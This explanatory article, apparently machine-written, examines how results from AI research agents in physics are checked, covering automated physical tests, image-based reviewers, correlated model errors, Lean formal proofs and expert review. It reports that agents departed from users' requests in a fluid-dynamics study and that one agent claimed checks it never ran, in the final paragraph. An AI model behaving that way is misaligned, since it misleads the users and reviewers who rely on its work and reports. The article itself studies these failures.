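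Their main example is copper, which consists of many small crystals called grains. When the metal is hot, large grains absorb small ones. The Skeptic checks that the run reached its planned end, that it started with the requested number of grains and that this number never rises. The number of grains N must also follow

1/N − 1/N₀ = kt

where N₀ is the starting number and k a positive rate. The fit must have an R² of at least 0.90, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a line. The Skeptic has other tests for an iron–chromium alloy that separates into two phases, including one that the total amount of chromium stays constant to within 0.001%. The single alloy run passed them all.

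The Skeptic accepted 15 of the 25 copper tasks. Six of the other ten never finished, which one could also have learned from the log. The physical tests therefore changed the verdict on only four runs, all of which failed because their R² was between 0.75 and 0.89.

Those four may be false alarms. When there are few grains, N falls in large jumps, so even a correct run can fit a line badly. Expert-written simulations at 450 and 600 K had R² values of 0.750 and 0.804, so the Skeptic would have rejected them too. Manna and colleagues applied somewhat stricter criteria to a larger set of runs. With 20 grains at 500 K, 20 of 40 runs met them, although the runs differed only in their random starting arrangement. With 200 grains, all 40 did.

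The tests can also be too lenient. In four of the unfinished runs, the system used placeholder values for the material, which made the grain boundaries far too mobile. Three of these runs still fitted the law with an R² of 0.92, because the law allows any positive k. If they had finished, the Skeptic might have accepted them. Comparing k with its expected value for copper would have exposed the error.

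The test of the starting number of grains may also have failed. Five of the published prompts ask for between 40 and 200 grains, but none of the 25 recorded runs started with more than 30. If the prompts and results are numbered the same way, the Skeptic accepted all five of these runs. This may be because it compares the run with the plan another agent wrote instead of with the user's prompt.

A further test compares several temperatures. The rate should grow as exp(−Q/k_BT), where T is the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and Q is the activation energy, an input to the simulation. With 100 grains, k rose from 5.50 to 16.69 (in millionths per nanosecond) between 450 and 550 K, which gives

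Q = k_B ln(16.69/5.50) / (1/450 − 1/550) ≈ 0.237 eV

The input was 0.230 eV. The recovered value was 0.296 eV with only 15 grains and 0.228 eV when extrapolated to large numbers of grains. This is good evidence that the simulations handle temperature correctly, but it doesn't test whether 0.230 eV is right for copper. It also can't detect a mobility that is wrong by the same factor at every temperature, because such an error leaves Q unchanged.

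Manna and colleagues planted no faults, so the Skeptic's detection rate is unknown. They emphasise that it accepted exactly the runs that met the benchmark's own criteria, but those criteria include the same R² limit. Their controlled ablation doesn't involve the Skeptic and tests only how well the system writes input files. The full system wrote valid files for all eight tasks every time, while Claude Opus 4.8 alone averaged five, but the full system fills in a template that the developers wrote.

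### The image reader in AI CFD Scientist

AI CFD Scientist adds a check for runs that finish without any warning in the log. One agent chooses the quantities to plot and another writes the plotting script. A vision model checks whether the figures are readable and then whether the flow matches a written description of the experiment.

The image reader caught an error in a study of flow over a backward-facing step. The flow separates at the step and rejoins the floor some distance downstream, so this distance must be positive. The analysis program put it at −0.0332 step heights for one turbulence model and −0.0383 for each of the other three, and three different models are unlikely to agree so closely. The image reader flagged the numbers, and the system declined to rank the models. ARIS and DeepScientist found distances between 6.55 and 7.84 step heights and ranked the models without comparing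 them with measurements. A one-line test that the distance is positive would also have caught the error.

The image reader also caught 14 of 16 planted faults, but this is less convincing evidence because it flagged all four undamaged controls too. A rule that rejected everything would have caught two more faults with the same number of false alarms. Somasekharan and colleagues attribute the false alarms to descriptions of the controls that mentioned outputs the test didn't plot, and they expect better results in normal use. They may be right, but this experiment doesn't show that the image reader can tell a good run from a bad one.

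Most of the faults were also simple. In eight cases the researchers deleted files or overwrote data with zeros, which a short script could detect. In four more they left the flow unchanged and edited the description to require an impossible value. In the other four they cut the run short. The image reader missed two of these because the researchers had also changed the planned end time, so the runs looked complete. Comparing the first and second halves of the final stretch of the run is a better test for an unsettled flow.

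Somasekharan and colleagues report that the image reader caught 7 of 21 silent failures in their ordinary studies. They call this a catch rate "over runs that already passed the solver-level reviewer loop", so it is unclear whether all 21 were faulty. They planted faults instead of running the whole system without the image reader, so its effect on the final results is unknown.

### Who writes the checks and who can change them

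In AutoMOOSE, the developers wrote the tests and the limits. A repair program can change the time step, the mesh or the length of a run, but the same tests are applied to each new run. The program can try at most three times, which matters because every retry is another chance for a bad run to pass.

AI CFD Scientist gives its agents more influence over the standard. One agent writes the description that the image reader uses, and another can revise it after a rejection. The design forbids them to change the quantity under study or relax the criteria, but agents still departed from what users asked for. In the step study, the user asked for four turbulence models on the same mesh, including a Reynolds-stress model. The agent replaced that model with a second version of k–ε and used meshes of 26,960 to 38,068 cells. In the task with the coefficient β, the user asked for values around 6, and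 the agent tried 0.15 to 0.45. None of the recorded verdicts on these cases mentions the changes. Comparing the input files with the user's original request would have revealed them before the first run.

CFD Forge is stricter because a fixed program decides whether to accept a result. In one session, a user asked whether a result depended on the mesh. The agent repeated the simulation on a finer mesh, both runs passed their checks, and the agent proposed accepting the result. The program rejected the proposal because nobody had set a limit on how much the result could change between meshes.

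Giving checks the power to overrule an AI model may matter less than the checks themselves. When the model tested by Oza and colleagues could see the check results, it never proposed accepting a faulty run in 93 decisions, so overruling it did not change which runs were accepted. They tested only one small model this way, and another might propose accepting a run despite a failed check.

It also matters when people set the limits. Oza and colleagues set the limits for the nozzle before the first agent session, but they changed the step checks twice during the sessions to repair faults. Their check on the turbulent cube came after the run, but any limit on growth below the measured factor of 2.1 would have led to the same rejection.

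Besides mistaking the start-up message for a fatal error, CFD Forge had an early mass-balance check that compared values from before and after a restart, which made a healthy run seem to lose or gain mass. When Oza and colleagues replayed the mass-balance case, the model stopped the run if it was given the faulty result. Without that result, it correctly requested more time in all five attempts.

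The table gives the cheapest test that will usually reveal each type of error.

| Type of error | Cheapest test that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The run differs from what the user asked for | Compare the input files with the original request |
| A coefficient has a missing or extra power of length, time or density | Dimensional analysis |
| The Reynolds number doesn't match its label | Recalculate it from speed, size and viscosity |
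| Output is missing or consists of zeros | A short script that inspects the files |
| A sign or pure number is wrong | A limiting case in which that term matters |
| A boundary condition is wrong | A limiting case, such as the state after a very long time |
| The program treats one direction differently from another | Mirror or rotate the input |
| Mass leaks out or appears from nowhere | A mass balance that includes stored mass |
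| The scheme removes or adds energy | An energy budget |
| An apparent effect comes from the coordinates | A quantity that is the same in all coordinates |
| The run stopped before the flow settled | Compare the two halves of the final stretch |
| The grid or time step is too coarse | A convergence test on three grids |
| The program doesn't solve its stated equation | A manufactured solution in which every term contributes |
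| Someone tuned a number to fit one case | Comparison with a reference at a second parameter point |
| The stated equation is wrong for the real system | Comparison with measurements |

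## Independent recalculation, formal proof and expert review

An agent that misunderstands a problem can write a wrong program and then choose tests that the program passes. A second check, whether by a person, another program, a proof or a measurement, helps most when it is unlikely to contain the same mistake.

### Two checkers and the errors they share

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of the errors in a calculation. The chance that both miss a given error is

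p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is 0.1 and ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same errors. Independent misses give 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second checker then catches only 45% of what the first one missed, instead of 90%.

A mediocre second checker can therefore be more useful than a good one who tends to miss the same errors as the first. If the first checker misses 10% of errors, a second who independently misses 30% reduces the share missed by both to 3%.

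Running the same program again catches little beyond hardware faults and random scatter. A second program written from the same equations can catch coding mistakes but not an omission in the equations, such as the heat that the graphite rod loses through its sides. Finding that omission requires a fresh derivation from the physics or measuring the rod's temperature. The nine-loop amplitude was checked by a fresh derivation, since its two routes relied on different assumptions. Switching to another language model is a weaker safeguard. All three models in Schwartz's project mishandled the same convention, and the agents that reviewed *spectroxide* missed a bug in the term they were asked to audit.

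Separate groups of experts can also make the same error. The muon, a heavy relative of the electron, behaves like a tiny magnet, and physicists compare its measured strength with a prediction made up of many small contributions. In the 1990s, two groups calculated one of these contributions, and both gave its largest part the wrong sign. Marc Knecht and Andreas Nyffeler found the mistake in 2001. Masashi Hayakawa and Toichiro Kinoshita, who belonged to one of the groups, traced their own error to the way a computer algebra program defined a mathematical symbol. Correcting the sign reduced the gap between theory and experiment from 2.6 standard deviations to 1.6.

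Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if each had picked at random among three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

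The 60% can't be used as ρ in the formula, because it describes which mistake the models made when both failed. These studies also used older models and mostly short-answer questions. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for long physics derivations. Still, a reviewer isn't independent just because it comes from another company.

The second agent's check is more independent if it receives the question without the first agent's answer or explanation. Yeadon and colleagues showed that models given a false answer labelled as correct tend to find fault with sound derivations. An agent that sees the first result is therefore partly checking whether it can agree with that result.

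### How research agents are checked

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what the developers of such agents publish. They read the full papers on 24 runnable systems, selected from 125 candidate works. Most of the systems were for machine learning research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems. Only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% had papers that reported any method of checking that a finding was new. Ding and colleagues call this the verification gap.

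Nine of the systems ran a closed loop, in which the results of one experiment determine the next without a person stepping in. In seven, the loop only repeated an automatic test. The developers of the eighth claimed a validation that nobody outside their team had checked. The ninth was the only one with external validation inside the loop, and it was built before language-model agents.

The sample is small and contains few systems that do physics. The 38% figure for novelty checks is also less certain than the one for released files, because the two people who classified the papers separately agreed about it less often. But the pattern matches the physics cases, where readers can usually obtain the program but often can't find out how the agent arrived at it.

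Ding and colleagues rank ways of checking a claim, with formal proof at the top, above executable tests and physical measurements, and human judgement and the opinion of a language model near the bottom. This order makes sense for deciding whether a statement follows from its assumptions. In physics, somebody also has to decide whether it is the right statement to prove, which a proof checker cannot do.

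### What a formal proof covers

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for a person. In Lean, a user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a special language. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.

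In 1998 Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. After years of work, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014.

Lean's kernel doesn't check whether definitions mean what a physicist would expect. In Lean's standard library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero. This is consistent, but it makes the gravitational energy −GMm/r equal to 0 at r = 0, where a physicist would call it undefined. The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem's assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so if a theorem assumes that one point on a rod is at both 0 °C and 100 °C at the same time, Lean would accept a proof of any claim about the rod.

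Lean code written by an AI needs further checks, because an agent can add the disputed claim as an axiom or leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% of them came with Lean code, but in many cases nobody had yet systematically run the tests that such code needs. Lean's kernel also had a bug, described in August, that could let it accept a false proof. A Lean proof is still evidence for a result, and the three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code.

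### An error in the two-Higgs-doublet model

Physicists have begun to formalise their own subject. Joseph Tooby-Smith, who helped build a Lean library for physics, formalised a widely cited 2006 result by Maniatis and colleagues about the two-Higgs-doublet model. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026), he reports that the 2006 paper's central theorem is false.

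The Higgs field gives elementary particles their mass, and the model adds a second such field. Its potential energy must have a lowest value, because otherwise the fields could grow forever while releasing energy. Let K be the overall strength of the two fields and k the "direction", which describes how the strength is divided between them and how they are aligned. The potential is then

V = K J₂(k) + K² J₄(k)

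where J₂ and J₄ depend only on the direction. For large K, the second term dominates unless J₄ is zero. The 2006 paper therefore required that in every direction either J₄ > 0, or J₄ = 0 and J₂ ≥ 0. It treated this as both necessary and sufficient for stability.

The condition does give the energy a floor in each direction. But if J₂ is negative, the floor is at

−J₂²/(4J₄)

and this can get deeper without limit as the direction changes. A simple example is two aligned fields of strengths a and b with the potential

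V = −2ab + 4b⁴

Along the line b = ra, the lowest value of V is −1/(4r²), which is −25 for r = 0.1 and −2,500 for r = 0.01. When b = 0, V is zero. V therefore has a lower bound in each direction, but no single bound holds for all directions. Setting b = 0.5 shows the instability directly, since V = 0.25 − a then decreases without limit as a grows.

The mistake is easy to overlook because each line of the argument sounds right. In Lean, "for every direction there is a floor" and "there is one floor that holds for every direction" are different statements, and the first does not prove the second. A numerical search along randomly chosen directions might well miss the problem, since it would find a finite minimum along each one.

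The error affects only borderline potentials, in which J₄ reaches zero somewhere. If J₄ is positive in every direction, a common floor does exist. The formal proof applies to the potential as written and can't show whether quantum corrections change it or whether nature has a second Higgs doublet. Tooby-Smith describes the error as the first non-trivial one in a physics paper found by formalisation, to his knowledge. Finding one this early is worrying, but few physics papers have been formalised, so this case is little evidence of how common such errors are.

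### Proofs about equation solvers

A proof can also cover a program that solves equations. *Shock with Confidence* (Jonathan Gorard and Ammar Hakim, 2025) describes a system for equations whose solutions form shocks. The user specifies the equations, and the system generates a solver written in C. It then tries to prove that the solver is stable, conserves the quantities it should and respects basic physical requirements.

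Burgers' equation shows what such a proof involves. At a jump from u_L on the left to u_R on the right, one common solver uses the average of the two values as the speed. For the solver to conserve u, this speed multiplied by the jump has to equal the difference in flow:

½(u_L + u_R)(u_R − u_L) = ½u_R² − ½u_L²

Multiplying out the left side proves this for all values, whereas a test checks only the values someone tried. The finite-difference program in which the shock stood still has no such identity, so an attempt to prove conservation would have failed before anyone ran the program.

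Computer arithmetic complicates these proofs because the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0. A proof that rearranges terms as in school algebra may therefore not apply to the program. Gorard and Hakim built their prover to allow only the rearrangements that computer arithmetic permits.

An approach like this could suit agents well. An agent would write a short specification that a physicist can read, and the generator would produce the thousands of lines of code. But the specification could still be wrong. A solver for Burgers' equation that has been proved correct will still run with the wrong viscosity, and proofs about the interior of the grid don't show that the user chose the right boundary conditions.

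### OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger formal result. Yang–Mills theories describe all the fundamental forces except gravity. As 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains, physicists have used them successfully for decades with well-tested approximations and simulations. But nobody had proved that the exact quantum theory exists, meaning that it satisfies a consistent set of axioms.

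Physicists simulate Yang–Mills theory on a grid of points in space and time, and their results converge as the grid gets finer. This is numerical evidence that a limit exists. An existence proof is harder because it has to show that there is a theory without a grid and that it has the properties a quantum theory should have.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to act as shepherds for them. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, chaired the physics committee. Its other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026).

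The committee started with the Lean version of the proof. In their statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean version matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Lean could check whether the proof established those statements.

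In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues report that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them. OpenAI's model has therefore proved that pure Yang–Mills theory exists.

A theorem of this kind could be too weak if it showed only that "a quantum theory obeying the axioms" exists, because even an uninteresting theory, in which particles never interact, satisfies the usual axioms. The official description of the Yang–Mills prize problem, which Jaffe wrote with Edward Witten, therefore also requires the theory to agree at very short distances with the predictions that physicists already trust.

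#### What physicists dispute about it

The proof addresses only the first part of the prize problem, existence. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The second part is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. That proof would bear more directly on what physicists observe, because the mass gap is connected with why the strong nuclear force has such a short range. 4 gravitons also points out that the missing existence proof rarely mattered in practice. A physicist who computes the mass of a proton will get the same number as before.

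According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI's claims extend beyond pure Yang–Mills theory to quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and the strong force, and to a unified theory that would complete the Standard Model of particle physics at very small distances. The committee released its remaining material on 25 November and marked each item as unassessed. Even if all the proofs are valid, a consistent completion of the Standard Model is only one candidate, and experiments would have to test whether it describes nature.

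Douglas and colleagues also found that the submission doesn't properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. This is unfair to the people who did that work and makes the proof harder to review, because readers can't easily tell which parts specialists have known for years and which need the closest attention.

The committee's decision to hold back the proof while checking it angered many mathematicians. The committee published the first part of the proof on 10 November. In a later statement, it still argued that a short, fixed delay is useful because the result can then appear with an explanation of what it establishes. But it accepted that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it, and it suspended the practice until physicists have discussed the matter openly. Early release lets more people look for faults, but a 1,147-page proof with a slightly wrong theorem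 at the front could waste a great deal of their time.

### Claude and the Hawking–Page transition

Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) announced two results on 17 November. One concerns the Hawking–Page transition. In a universe with negative curvature, hot radiation can coexist with a black hole, and above a certain temperature the black hole becomes more stable than the radiation. Holography matches this change to one in a quantum theory without gravity, where particles resembling quarks and gluons stop being confined.

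The related preprint of 7 November, according to EconoTimes, reports a quartic coefficient, meaning the number in front of a fourth power. Near a transition, physicists often write the free energy as

F = au² + bu⁴ + cu⁶

where u is zero on one side of the transition and nonzero on the other, and a falls as the temperature rises. If b is positive, u grows smoothly from zero. If b is negative, it jumps. With b = −1 and c = 1, for example, u goes straight from 0 to about 0.71 when a falls to 0.25. The sign of b therefore decides what kind of transition it is, and one wrong sign in a long calculation could reverse the conclusion.

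This makes the result a good candidate for independent recalculation. In 2005, Aharony and colleagues calculated the corresponding coefficient for pure Yang–Mills theory on a small sphere and found it to be negative. Another group could first test its program on that case, then repeat the new calculation, ideally organising the terms differently.

The link with black holes is less direct than it sounds in the headline. The calculation applies at weak coupling, when the particles in the quantum theory interact only slightly, while the ordinary black hole description is reliable at strong coupling. Physicists would like to know whether the transition is of the same kind in both cases, but a correct coefficient at weak coupling can't establish what happens at intermediate coupling.

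Anthropic's second problem belongs to the modular bootstrap, which resembles the bootstrap used for the nine-loop amplitude. It restricts the possible energies of a quantum theory by demanding that a quantity Z, which adds up contributions from all its states, obey an exact symmetry. In units where the space is a circle of length 2π, the condition without rotation is

Z(β) = Z(4π²/β)

where β is one divided by the temperature. A proposed list of energies that breaks this equation is wrong, whoever produced it. A list that satisfies it may still fail other requirements, such as that the number of states at each energy be a whole number.

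### What an expert reader adds

An expert can ask whether a calculation addresses the problem it is supposed to solve. On 25 November, a paper by a Stanford physicist, which credited GPT-6 Astra in its acknowledgements, claimed a quantum theory of gravity, and OpenAI's leaders shared it online. The next day, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim published a critique, *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), in which he calls the paper's author a serious physicist but argues that the paper doesn't come close to its goal.

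Oppenheim objects mostly to the paper's starting point, canonical quantisation, which turns the variables of Einstein's theory into quantum operators. That programme stalled in the 1980s. He finds that the paper sidesteps some of the old problems and assumes away or leaves out the rest.

One of these problems is the order of the operators. In classical physics, position x and momentum p are numbers, and x²p² is the same in any order. In quantum mechanics, xp − px = iħ, so the order matters. Two reasonable quantum versions of x²p² are

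xp²x and ½(x²p² + p²x²)

and they differ by ħ². Both become x²p² in the classical limit, so the classical theory can't tell a physicist which one to use. In a theory of gravity there are infinitely many such choices. An agent could pick one, carry out every later step perfectly and pass a check by another agent that started from the same choice.

Experts can also see value in work that fails a check. Lee (2026) recounts in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* that the first proof Claude gave Francesco Zamponi and Giorgio Parisi was faulty. A proof checker would have rejected it, but the two physicists saw that its approach was promising and finished the work.

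But experts can be biased or make mistakes. Oppenheim works on a competing approach to gravity. The criticism may still be right, but a reader should look at the specific objections and not only at the verdict. Some human solutions in TheoPhysEval were also wrong, so an expert's disagreement with an agent is a reason to recalculate.

### More papers than readers

Experts' time is the scarcest resource in this system. A physicist can order a calculation from Astra for less than $3, but Dixon spent two weeks confirming the nine-loop amplitude. One person reading ten pages per working day would need more than five months to read the Yang–Mills proof.

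Kagan-Kans reports that AI has already led to a sharp increase in new physics papers. If a field produces 150 papers a month and its referees can properly read only 100, the backlog after a year is 600 papers, or six months of reading. In practice, referees will probably read each paper less carefully, which is harder to notice than a backlog.

Agents can do some of the reading. Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and a reviewing agent flags 80% of these along with 10% of the sound papers. It flags 240 papers, and about 5% of the remaining 760 are faulty, down from 20%. If the same model helped to write the papers, it will share some of their errors and may catch fewer of them. If it catches only 45% of the faulty papers and still flags 10% of the sound ones, about 13% of the papers it passes are faulty.

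Fast recalculation could also reduce referees' workload. Kagan-Kans mentions a Turkish physicist whose calculations for a doctoral thesis took a year and filled 500 pages. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the core of this work in ten hours. An author could have an AI agent repeat a paper's calculations before submission, and a referee could then concentrate on the assumptions and on any step where the two versions disagree.

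Mathematicians face the same problem and have started to plan for it. At a meeting in October, 32 of them recommended supplementing existing practice with formal proof and having subject experts guide the shared libraries of definitions. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) acknowledges that many of its proposed changes may temporarily add to the burden on faculty. The recommendation about libraries seems especially useful for physics. If specialists agree on a formal definition of Yang–Mills theory, later committees won't have to start by checking whether a theorem defines the theory correctly.

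### Comparison with experiment

A measurement is independent in a way that a second calculation cannot be, because the behavior of a muon, for example, does not depend on the sign convention used in a calculation. A measurement can therefore expose a wrong equation that has passed every software check and expert review. But it tests the equation, the numerical method, the input values and the apparatus together, so any of them could be the cause when theory and experiment disagree.

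Experiments need interpretation too. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that made dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny raised doubts about whether it had identified its products correctly. The lab did produce physical powders, but identifying them depended on software that matched their X-ray patterns to known structures.

Agreement with a measurement is most convincing if the theorist fixed the prediction beforehand. A single person can ensure this by withholding some measurements until the agent has submitted its code and predictions.

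For quantum gravity, there is usually nothing to hold back. Its effects should become strong at the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ billion electronvolts, which is roughly 900 trillion times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists instead ask whether a theory is consistent and whether it reproduces accepted results. One standard target is the entropy of a black hole, which in suitable units is a quarter of the horizon's area:

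S = A/4

Physicists in the field know in advance that a black hole's entropy should be A/4, where A is the horizon area in Planck units, and some theories have a free parameter that can be adjusted to match it. In loop quantum gravity, for example, physicists originally used the factor of 1/4 to set such a parameter. This is legitimate if the same value then works for every kind of black hole, but obtaining the 1/4 no longer tests the theory. An agent asked to "derive the black-hole entropy" also knows the expected answer, so a referee should ask what the calculation would have given if that answer had been A/3.

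Theories like this are also hard to judge because specialists disagree about which consistency conditions matter most, and no experiment has settled the question. Agents can produce new candidate theories much faster than physicists can resolve those disagreements.

### What to publish with a result

Whoever checks the work later needs to see how the agent got there. For a result that an agent derived or simulated, a useful record contains:

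- the exact version of the code, its libraries and the input files, with the random seeds of any simulation
- the model's name and version, the harness and its settings, and whether the agent could search the web
- all the prompts and the full log, including the points where a person stepped in and what that person said
- the tests, with the source of every expected value and a note of any test or tolerance that changed along the way
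- the failed attempts, and how many there were
- for a formal proof, the theorem and its definitions in ordinary language, along with the axioms the proof uses

The number of attempts is easy to leave out and can change the meaning of a result. Suppose a wrong calculation has a 5% chance of passing a particular check. If an agent makes 20 independent attempts and reports only one that passed, the chance that at least one wrong calculation would get through is

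1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A reader who sees only the successful run would take the check far too seriously.

Reusing the random seed is enough to repeat many simulations, but it rarely makes a commercial language model repeat its reasoning, and companies retire old models. The log may therefore be the only evidence of why the agent chose a certain approximation, so it has to be saved during the work. The teams behind *spectroxide* and CLAX-PT lost their transcripts, and the preprint on the black-hole transition doesn't identify the version of Claude that did the calculation.

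A full log can run to millions of tokens, so few people will read all of it. A short index helps, with one line for each important decision and a pointer to its place in the log. The agent can draft the index, but a person should compare some entries with the log, because Schwartz's agent reported checks it had never done.
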